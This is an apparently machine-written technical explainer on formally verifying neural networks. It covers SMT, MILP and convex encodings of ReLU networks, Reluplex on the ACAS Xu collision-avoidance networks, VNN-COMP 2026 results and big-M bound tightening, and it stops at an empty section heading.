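# Encoding neural networks for SMT solvers and convex optimisation, and where direct translation fails

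## How a trained network becomes a set of constraints

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a trained neural network for every input in a given range. A single proof covers the whole range, which usually contains infinitely many inputs, while testing checks only chosen inputs. Proof is useful because otherwise accurate networks can be fragile. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the label the network gives it, and an attacker can search for such changes. In a malware filter or a car's camera, this fragility is a security vulnerability, and passing every test is only weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

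The usual way to prove that a network has a property is to write the network and the property as mathematical constraints and give them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella. Their test network had a single hidden layer of three neurons, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021).

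### The query

Once training has finished, a network is an ordinary function. Its weights are fixed numbers, and anyone who holds the file could in principle write the formula out on paper. A property of that function has two halves: an input condition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, and an output condition Q, which the answers must meet. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the whole statement, with f for the network, as

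    for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

The solvers in question look for one set of values that works, so a verifier (a tool that tries to prove a property or find an input that breaks it) turns the statement round and searches for an exception:

    is there an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))?

"Satisfiable" means that an exception to the property exists, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that the input region contains no exception, which proves the property. Papers differ in what they negate, so the convention is worth checking in each one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem so that "no" means a violation exists, while *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses "property" for whatever the solver is trying to satisfy, which in practice is often the bad behaviour.

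A counterexample is also easier to trust than a proof that none exists, because anyone can confirm it by running the network once on that input. The proof depends on a large, heavily optimised program having no bugs, so some verifiers also produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe.

In practice a query consists of two files, one holding the network in ONNX format and the other holding the property in a language called VNN-LIB. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list these as the standard formats of the field's yearly contest. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, keep the network out of the property file so that the verifier works from the same file that the deployed system executes. But this makes the meaning of a query depend on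 ONNX, which has no formal definition. They therefore specify what the new version of VNN-LIB needs from any network format, and use this to define a query as the question of whether some assignment of inputs to the given networks makes every assertion true. Files in the older version can be clumsy. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, and the person writing it has to do the negation by hand.

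### Layers as equations

Each layer does two things. It takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and then it passes every sum through a fixed nonlinear function, most often ReLU, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With W for the layer's table of weights and b for its constant offsets, layer k is

    z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾
    h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾)

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. The last layer normally leaves out the ReLU. The encoding has a variable for every z and every h in the network, so a solution is a complete record of one run, hidden neurons included. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) puts the entire query into one formula this way: x lies in the input region, and all the layer equations hold, and the property fails. The equations have no direction. A solver can start from the forbidden output and work back towards the inputs if that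 turns out to be quicker.

The weighted sums are easy to handle because each one is a linear equation. Linear equations and inequalities define a convex region, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear programming can find a point in such a region, or show that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Linear constraints joined by "and" cannot describe a ReLU exactly, because its graph has a bend. Any set defined by such constraints contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The pairs (z, h) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both lie on the ReLU graph, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, since ReLU(0) is 0. An exact description needs an "or": either z is positive and h equals z, or z is zero or negative and h equals 0. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes a query as a linear program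 plus a separate list of ReLU constraints. Any linear programming tool can solve the program without that list, but the program alone is a much looser description of the network. With the list included, each ReLU can be on or off. A choice of state for every ReLU is called an activation pattern. Fixing the pattern makes the network linear, but fifty ReLUs allow about 10¹⁵ patterns.

### Local robustness

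Most of the literature studies local robustness. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives x's known correct label to every input within ε of x. Distance is commonly measured as the largest change to any one coordinate. This is convenient because the inputs within ε of x then form a box, which can be described by linear inequalities. Euclidean distance would give a ball, which requires a quadratic constraint.

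Cordeiro and colleagues use a different definition, under which the output vector may move by at most some δ. The two definitions can give different results because an input close to the boundary between classes may change label while the output barely moves.

Albarghouthi's example of the label version is a network that sorts greyscale images into cats and dogs. Take an image c that it correctly labels "cat", with r1 and r2 as the scores for cat and dog, and allow every pixel to change by up to 0.1. The verifier then searches for a solution of

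    c_j − 0.1 ≤ x_j ≤ c_j + 0.1     for every pixel j
    0 ≤ x_j ≤ 1                     for every pixel j
    the layer equations, from x to r1 and r2
    r1 ≤ r2

The last line is the negated property, that dog's score equals or exceeds cat's. The second line keeps brightness within the valid range for an image. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function with exponentials that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the encoding can drop it and compare the raw scores. With ten classes, the last line becomes "at least one of nine rivals ties or wins", which a verifier can handle as nine separate queries. If all nine are unsatisfiable, the property is proved, but only for this image at this radius.

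### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs will serve for comparing methods by number. Its first layer is also the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang; the output is simpler. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and

    h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
    h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
    y  = h1 + h2

The property is "y is at most 2.5", so the query adds the constraint y > 2.5 and the solver looks for a solution. Four trial inputs suggest that there is none, since (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) give y = 2 and (0, 1) gives y = 1. These trials don't rule out a solution at an untested input. The next section shows that the maximum is 2.

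Of the ways to attempt a proof, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It replaces each number with a range and calculates with the ends. Adding two ranges means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Negating a range means negating both ends and swapping them. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. Here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each range into [0, 2], and adding the results shows that y lies in [0, 4].

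Since 4 is more than 2.5, interval arithmetic cannot prove the property, even though it holds with room to spare. Every step except the last is exact, and h1 and h2 can each reach 2. But h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), and the final addition combines the two maxima as if one input could produce both. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] the method returns [−1, 1], because a range does not record which input produced each value.

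The range [0, 4] is wider than necessary, but it is not wrong. A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound because the true outputs always lie inside the computed range, so it would correctly prove "y is at most 5". It is not complete, because it has to answer "unknown" for "y is at most 2.5". Even a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound, so it is more useful to compare sound verifiers by how much they prove and how fast. Albarghouthi also calls an encoding sound if it includes all of the network's behaviour and complete if it adds no other behaviour. Urban and Miné point out that the soundness of complete methods normally holds for exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round their results.

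Even a loose range can settle the state of a ReLU. If the lower bound on z is above zero, the ReLU is always on and h equals z. If the upper bound is zero or less, h is always 0. In both cases the "or" disappears from the constraints. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and the solver has to consider both states. Both ReLUs of the small network are unstable on the full input square, where the sums range over [−2, 2]. If the region is reduced to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], both sums lie in [0.25, 1.25], so both ReLUs are always on. The network then reduces to y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, and the property follows directly in that region. The difficulty of a query depends heavily on how many ReLUs remain unstable, which depends on the input region as much as on the network.

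### Three kinds of solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether some assignment makes a logical formula over a given theory true. The usual theory for networks is linear real arithmetic, which consists of linear inequalities over real numbers joined by "and", "or" and "not". Albarghouthi builds the formula with one piece for each neuron and one for each connection. The piece for a ReLU is a pair of if-then statements, "if z > 0 then h = z" and "if z ≤ 0 then h = 0". For a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, the formula's solutions correspond exactly to the network's runs. The formula grows only in proportion to the network, but the number of "or"s in it makes it hard to solve. SMT solvers can also combine theories, so one formula could cover both the network and the string-handling code that prepares its input, although as of Albarghouthi's book most research on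 constraint-based verification had stayed with linear real arithmetic.

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, consists of linear constraints and a linear quantity to maximise or minimise, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU, the encoding adds a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on) and ties it to z and h with big-M constraints. This encoding too is exact over the real numbers, but it needs finite bounds on every unstable z before the solver starts. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's four-layer example, bounds computed layer by layer show that one of the four hidden ReLUs is always on, so three 0-or-1 variables are enough, and the solver reports that the negated query is infeasible. A MILP can also find the largest possible y, rather than only test whether y can exceed 2.5.

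A convex encoding avoids splitting unstable ReLUs into cases, but it is no longer exact. Every local optimum of a convex program is also global, so a solver has finished once it can no longer improve its answer. The convex programs used here are linear and semidefinite programs. The input box, the weighted sums and the stable ReLUs carry over unchanged. The encoding replaces each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, a looser set of constraints that allows everything the ReLU can do and some things it can't. The standard relaxation fills in a triangle around the ReLU's bent line. A property proved for the relaxation also holds for the network, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it breaks the property in the relaxation and not in the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that piecewise-linear queries can be solved exactly in principle, but that people often relax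 them for speed.

### What direct translation means, and how it fails

Direct translation here means writing one block of constraints per neuron from the network's equations and giving the result to a general-purpose solver. It can fail because there are too many cases to check. The problem is NP-complete, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) illustrates this by building ReLU networks from arbitrary logic puzzles, so that verifying the network amounts to solving the puzzle. Relaxing the constraints to avoid these cases can leave bounds too loose to prove anything, as when the bound was 4 and the true maximum was 2. Some networks also use functions outside the solver's theory. Pulina and Tacchella's neurons used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that linear arithmetic can only enclose in pieces, and Urban and Miné report that making the encoding ten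 times more precise made it a hundred times larger. A proof may also not hold for the deployed network, because the proof uses real numbers and the network rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a search method by Jia and Rinard that finds rounded inputs that violate certified properties. Finally, some properties are clear in English but hard to express as linear inequalities, such as the requirement that any program that does the same thing as a given piece of malware, and looks similar to it, is still labelled malware.

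## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks given to an SMT solver

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to calculate whether its own aircraft should hold course or turn. An early design stored the answers in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Because certified avionics hardware has little memory, the developers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB. These networks became the field's standard test after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of them with a purpose-built SMT solver. Until then, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), SMT solvers had handled only networks of fewer than ten neurons.

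### The networks and two of their properties

The system uses seven quantities: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to it, its relative heading ψ, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers fixed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The developers divided the system this way for hardware reasons, but Kuper and colleagues note that it also made verification easier, because each network is smaller than a single network for all the combinations would be.

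Earlier validation of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties to be proved over whole regions. Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, and requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1500. In feet and feet per second, the query is

    ρ ≥ 55947.691,   v_own ≥ 1145,   v_int ≤ 60
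    the layer equations
    score(clear of conflict) > 1500

Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the solver looks for an input where it does:

    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,   −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,   ψ ≥ 3.10
    v_own ≥ 980,   v_int ≥ 960
    the layer equations
    score(clear of conflict) ≤ each of the other four scores

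Apart from the layer equations, the constraints here are linear inequalities joined by "and". Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, so its negation contains an "or" over the four other advisories, which is less convenient to encode.

### Choosing cases before doing arithmetic

A general SMT solver has no built-in notion of a ReLU, so the direct translation writes each one as an "or", known in logic as a disjunction. For the small network of the previous section, the query becomes

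    z1 = x1 + x2,   z2 = x1 − x2,   y = h1 + h2
    (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)  or  (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
    (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)  or  (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
    −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,   y > 2.5

Two ReLUs allow four activation patterns, and in each of them y is a linear function of the inputs:

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Inputs with this pattern | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 2, where x1 = 1 |
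| on | off | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so no pattern allows y > 2.5 and the property holds. The same procedure on one ACAS Xu network could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

An SMT solver may have to check nearly every combination of ReLU states because of how it divides the work. A SAT engine handles the "and"s and "or"s, treating each inequality as a symbol that is true or false. It picks a side of each "or" and passes the chosen inequalities to an arithmetic engine, which checks whether they can all hold together. An "or" that is still open adds nothing to that check, so in the small network h2 could be any number until the SAT engine picks a state for the second ReLU. Neither "on" nor "off" for the first ReLU therefore contradicts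 y > 2.5 by itself. In all four cases, the contradiction appears only after both states are chosen. SMT solvers do use contradictions to rule out other cases, but a contradiction that depends on nearly every choice rules out very few.

Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks with eight simple queries, each asking whether some output could reach a given value. All eight had solutions. With four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser given the mixed-integer version, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

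The comparison slightly favours Reluplex. The SMT solvers used exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues estimate are at least ten times slower than the floating-point numbers Reluplex used. The Gurobi encoding used "a very large positive constant" where bounds computed for each neuron would have made it tighter. Every query had a solution, so the test measured how fast the tools find inputs, not how well they prove that none exist.

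### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value so that the linear equations always hold, though some values may lie outside their bounds. It repeatedly moves an out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, and simplex can't change that variable directly. It first pivots, rewriting the equation so that a different variable stands alone on the left. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can change in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds, the constraints contradict one another and the search ends with "unsatisfiable".

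Katz and colleagues added a new kind of constraint, ReLU(z, h), which requires h = max(0, z). The search may violate it temporarily, just as it may violate a bound. To repair a violation, Reluplex changes either h or z to satisfy the constraint, pivoting first where necessary. Their implementation fixes all bound violations before it repairs any ReLU violations.

The small network shows the idea if the query asks for y ≥ 1.5, which has solutions. Every value starts at 0:

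| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| Raise y through h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 does not match z1 |
| Raise z1 through x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 exceeds 1; h2 does not match z2 |
| Lower x1, holding z1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 does not match z2 |
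| Lower z2, holding z1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | nothing |

The last row contains the values the network actually computes on the input (0.75, 0.75). Reluplex can reach it without fixing either ReLU as active or inactive.

Repairs can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, so Reluplex also tightens bounds, using the equations to work out how large or small a variable can be whatever its current value. In the original query, with y > 2.5, each h is at most 2 because its z is at most 2. Since h1 = y − h2, h1 must be greater than 0.5, so the first ReLU must be on. By the same argument, the second must be on. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts y > 2.5, so the query is unsatisfiable. Bound tightening shows this without splitting into cases, whereas the eager method, which picks states before it does any arithmetic, had to examine four.

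Bounds alone rarely determine whether every ReLU in a large network is on or off. Reluplex therefore uses lazy splitting. It counts the repairs it makes to each ReLU, and when a count reaches five, it splits on that ReLU and examines the "on" and "off" cases separately. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined the state of all the others. When a branch fails, the solver traces the contradiction to the splits that caused it. If the solver is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

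With exact arithmetic, the method always terminates with the right answer, because in the worst case it splits on every ReLU and leaves ordinary linear programs. But the implementation rounds its arithmetic. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness, so the proofs in their results depend on rounding not having changed the answers.

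### What the first runs found

These are the results for the ten properties, with running times added up over the networks tested:

| Property | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores at most 1500 | holds on 41 networks; 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | holds on 1; fails on 35 | 8 minutes; 23 hours |
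| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | holds on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear" | holds on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | holds on 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | holds on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout on 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | fails on 1 | 11 hours |
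| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | holds on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | holds on 1 | 5.5 hours |

The search stayed far from the worst case of 300 nested splits, even when proofs took days. The deepest nesting was 69, on property 8. Property 7 timed out, probably because it covers almost the whole input space of its network.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in effect in the property rather than the networks. The failure of property 8 was a real defect. The solver found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

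Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one network. At one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. They also managed to verify a stronger property, which compares the network's outputs on any two nearby inputs, but only for small networks.

Rüdiger Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, published the same year, describes a solver that also combines a SAT engine with linear programming. It includes a linear relaxation of every ReLU from the start, so even an undecided ReLU limits the values the solver can try. Kuper and colleagues counted both efforts among the more successful of the time, and noted that attempts on sigmoid networks had scaled far less well. They also observed that networks with many narrow layers were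 generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. In 2019, Katz and a larger group replaced Reluplex with Marabou, which kept the lazy treatment of ReLUs.

### Why some ReLU networks must be hard

Better engineering is unlikely to make a complete verifier fast on every network, because the verification problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a single run of the network is enough to check a counterexample. It is also NP-hard, because a fast verifier could be used to quickly solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

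A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses together. Katz and colleagues build a network from the formula. Every variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

    1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

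which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. For the clause "a or b or not c", the expression simplifies to 1 − ReLU(c − a − b). It is 0 only when c is true and both a and b are false, which is exactly when the clause fails. The network adds up the results of all n clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal n. It can if and only if the formula has a solution.

Because network inputs may be fractions, Katz and colleagues add a further expression for each input x, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and require its value to lie between 0 and ε to keep x close to 0 or 1. As printed, this doesn't work, because at x = 0.5 and for small ε the expression equals 0, which the requirement permits. The theorem still holds if we instead use the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) and require it to equal 0. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 at both ends and positive everywhere between,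 so x can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true).

Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, any complete verifier will be slow on some networks. But the networks in the proof have weights chosen to encode a logic puzzle, and their input region leaves every variable in the puzzle undetermined. Training isn't designed to produce such weights, and a small input region may leave few ReLUs undecided. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the ACAS Xu queries are hard or easy. Only running a solver could determine that, and in 2017 the difficulty varied from one property to the next.

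The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes a benchmark of such puzzle networks called SAT ReLU. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. One output checks the clauses and the other rejects fractional inputs. The benchmark is meant to catch bugs, since all the answers are known in advance. In 2026, four of the thirteen tools solved all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a solution for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable. The perfect scores don't contradict the theorem, because ordinary SAT solvers also solve 100-variable formulas easily.

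The difficulty of a query can also depend on how the network is represented. Another benchmark in the same competition uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing its outputs, which makes the property harder to prove. The original queries include some from ACAS Xu.

### The same queries in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. They covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as the Marabou group had done, and the other six properties on one network each, including property 7, on which Reluplex timed out. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved every query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. CORA solved 184.

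The first 45 queries in the published results are almost certainly property 1 on the 45 networks, judging by their number and their uniform answer. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each, while Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 it could finish. Some of that gap comes from hardware, since PyRAT and the other leading tools ran on machines with a GPU, but most of it must come from the method. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds layer by layer, without splitting into cases. It still solved 92 of the 186 queries.

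ACAS Xu also has only five inputs, far fewer than most networks, so a verifier can cut the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting cases on the ReLUs. PyRAT's developers say that it can do this on smaller problems. In the small network, interval arithmetic on the whole square gave y ≤ 4. If we cut the range of x2 into four equal strips, the two sums are at most 1.5 and 1 in the strip from 0 to 0.5, so y ≤ 2.5. The other three strips give the same bound, so interval arithmetic, the crudest method available, now proves the property. But halving the range of every input turns one box into 32 when there are five inputs, and into 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Success on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will work on image classifiers.

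### NeuralSAT: the same search with different arithmetic

Most of the best tools of 2026 are not SMT solvers in the 2017 sense. NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, stays closest to that design. It keeps the SMT search loop, in which a SAT engine proposes states for the ReLUs and learns from contradictions, but changes the arithmetic engine. Simplex works with exact equations for every neuron, while NeuralSAT computes an abstraction, a simpler region that encloses everything the network can do under the proposed states. If no point in that region violates the property, the proposed states cannot produce a counterexample, and the SAT engine can learn from that.

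*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* gives the general rule for such learning. If a set of ReLU states, combined with the rest of the query, admits no solution, then any solution must differ in at least one of those states, and the solver can add "not all of these together" to the formula. In the small network, if the first ReLU is off, then y = h2, which is at most 2, so y > 2.5 is impossible and the solver learns that the first ReLU is on. It learns the same about the second. With both on, y = 2·x1 and the search is over. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a contradiction that involves only three of them removes 2²⁹⁷ activation patterns in one step. A contradiction found in one part of the input region may not hold in other parts, so the solver may reuse what it learned only where the same constraints hold.

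The abstraction is looser than the network, so it can leave a query undecided. The solver then has to fix more ReLUs as active or inactive and try again. Once it has fixed them all, a linear program gives an exact answer.

In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries and all 100 SAT ReLU puzzles, and came fourth overall. It received 94 penalties, 86 of them on a benchmark of text classifiers. The competition penalises missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so the count doesn't show how many penalties were for false proofs.

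## Image classifiers written as mixed-integer programs

Katz and colleagues tried Gurobi on the ACAS Xu queries with one very large constant instead of separate bounds for each neuron. On an image classifier with thousands of ReLUs, the choice of bounds can determine whether solving takes a few seconds or more than an hour per image.

### Turning a ReLU into inequalities

Take a ReLU with input z and output h, and suppose z always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The big-M encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

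    h ≥ 0
    h ≥ z
    h ≤ u·a
    h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 0, then h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and h ≥ z requires z to be zero or negative. If a is 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z, and z can't be negative because h isn't. The variable a therefore indicates whether the ReLU is off or on. "M" is the traditional name for a constant large enough to switch off a constraint that shouldn't apply, and here −l and u serve as these constants.

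For the small network, both sums lie in [−2, 2], and the program is

    maximise y = h1 + h2
    z1 = x1 + x2,   z2 = x1 − x2,   −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
    h1 ≥ 0,   h1 ≥ z1,   h1 ≤ 2·a1,   h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a1)
    h2 ≥ 0,   h2 ≥ z2,   h2 ≤ 2·a2,   h2 ≤ z2 + 2·(1 − a2)
    a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

A solver starts by dropping the last line and letting a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves a linear program whose maximum is at least the true maximum. Adding the two upper limits on h1 cancels a1 and gives h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1. The same holds for h2, so y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The linear program reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where the network outputs 2, by setting a1 = a2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5.

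With bounds of −100 and 100 instead, the encoding is still exact when a1 and a2 are restricted to 0 or 1, and the maximum is still 2. Without that restriction, h1 can be as large as z1/2 + 50, and the linear program's maximum is 101.

Since neither 3 nor 101 proves that y is at most 2.5, the solver has to use branch and bound. It sets one of the variables to 0 and then to 1, solves a linear program for each case, and splits further only the cases whose bound is still above 2.5:

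| Case | Bound on y, using (−2, 2) | Bound on y, using (−100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 3 | 101 |
| ReLU 1 off | 2 | 51 |
| ReLU 1 on | 3 | 52 |
| ReLU 1 on, ReLU 2 off | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU 1 on, ReLU 2 on | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU 1 off, ReLU 2 off | not needed | 0 |
| ReLU 1 off, ReLU 2 on | not needed | 2 |

The solver needs five linear programs with the true bounds and all seven with the loose ones, because the loose bounds don't let it rule out any branch until both ReLUs are fixed. Two extra linear programs don't matter, but if the solver also can't rule out branches early with 100 unstable ReLUs, it has to work through 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

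Very large constants also cause numerical trouble. Solvers accept a value of a within a small tolerance of a whole number. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and u is a million, a ReLU that should be off can still output 10. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude values the network can produce. With u = 0.5 for both ReLUs, the program would give a maximum of 1, which would falsely imply that y never exceeds 1.5.

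### Better bounds

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that the four inequalities are exact and show that, if l and u are all we know about z, no linear constraints on z and h can be tighter. We usually know more, because z is a weighted sum of variables that have their own bounds. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) presents a tighter encoding that still needs only one 0-or-1 variable per ReLU. In the small network, this kind of encoding adds h1 ≤ 1 + x2, which holds when the ReLU is on because x1 ≤ 1, and when it is off because x2 ≥ −1. It similarly adds h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and summing the two gives y ≤ 2 without branching. But the number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, so a solver has to add them selectively.

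Tjeng and colleagues kept the simpler encoding and tightened the bounds l and u instead. Interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for z in the first layer but not in later ones. Maximising and minimising z with a linear program that contains the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers gives tighter ranges, but is slower. Their method, progressive bound tightening, runs interval arithmetic first and uses linear programming only if z could still have either sign, because a narrower range wouldn't improve the encoding of a ReLU already known to be stable.

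Suppose the small network had a third ReLU with input 3.5 − h1 − h2. Interval arithmetic puts h1 + h2 in [0, 4], so the input could be as low as −0.5 and the ReLU looks unstable. Solving the linear program gives a tighter upper bound of 3 on h1 + h2, so the input is at least 0.5. The ReLU is therefore always on and needs no 0-or-1 variable.

Tjeng and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributes by removing one part at a time. The test network classified MNIST images, which are 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

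| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total per image | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | none |
| Linear programming from the start for every neuron | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | none |
| Bounds valid for every possible image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| One constant M in place of −l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 3% |

The third version computes its bounds once, for all valid images, and reuses them. Its times exclude this computation, which takes about an hour. The bounds are computed without requiring the perturbed image to stay close to the original, so many more ReLUs look unstable.

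The last version uses the larger of −l and u on both sides, which loosens the relaxation. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 9, the relaxed encoding with the true bounds allows h to be as large as 0.9 at z = 0, while bounds of −9 and 9 allow 4.5. The error also carries into the bounds of every later layer. According to Tjeng and colleagues, three of the four earlier MILP verifiers used a single constant in this way.

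With the full method, the bounds eliminated nearly all of the search, and the solver didn't have to branch at all on at least half of the images.

### How many images they could settle

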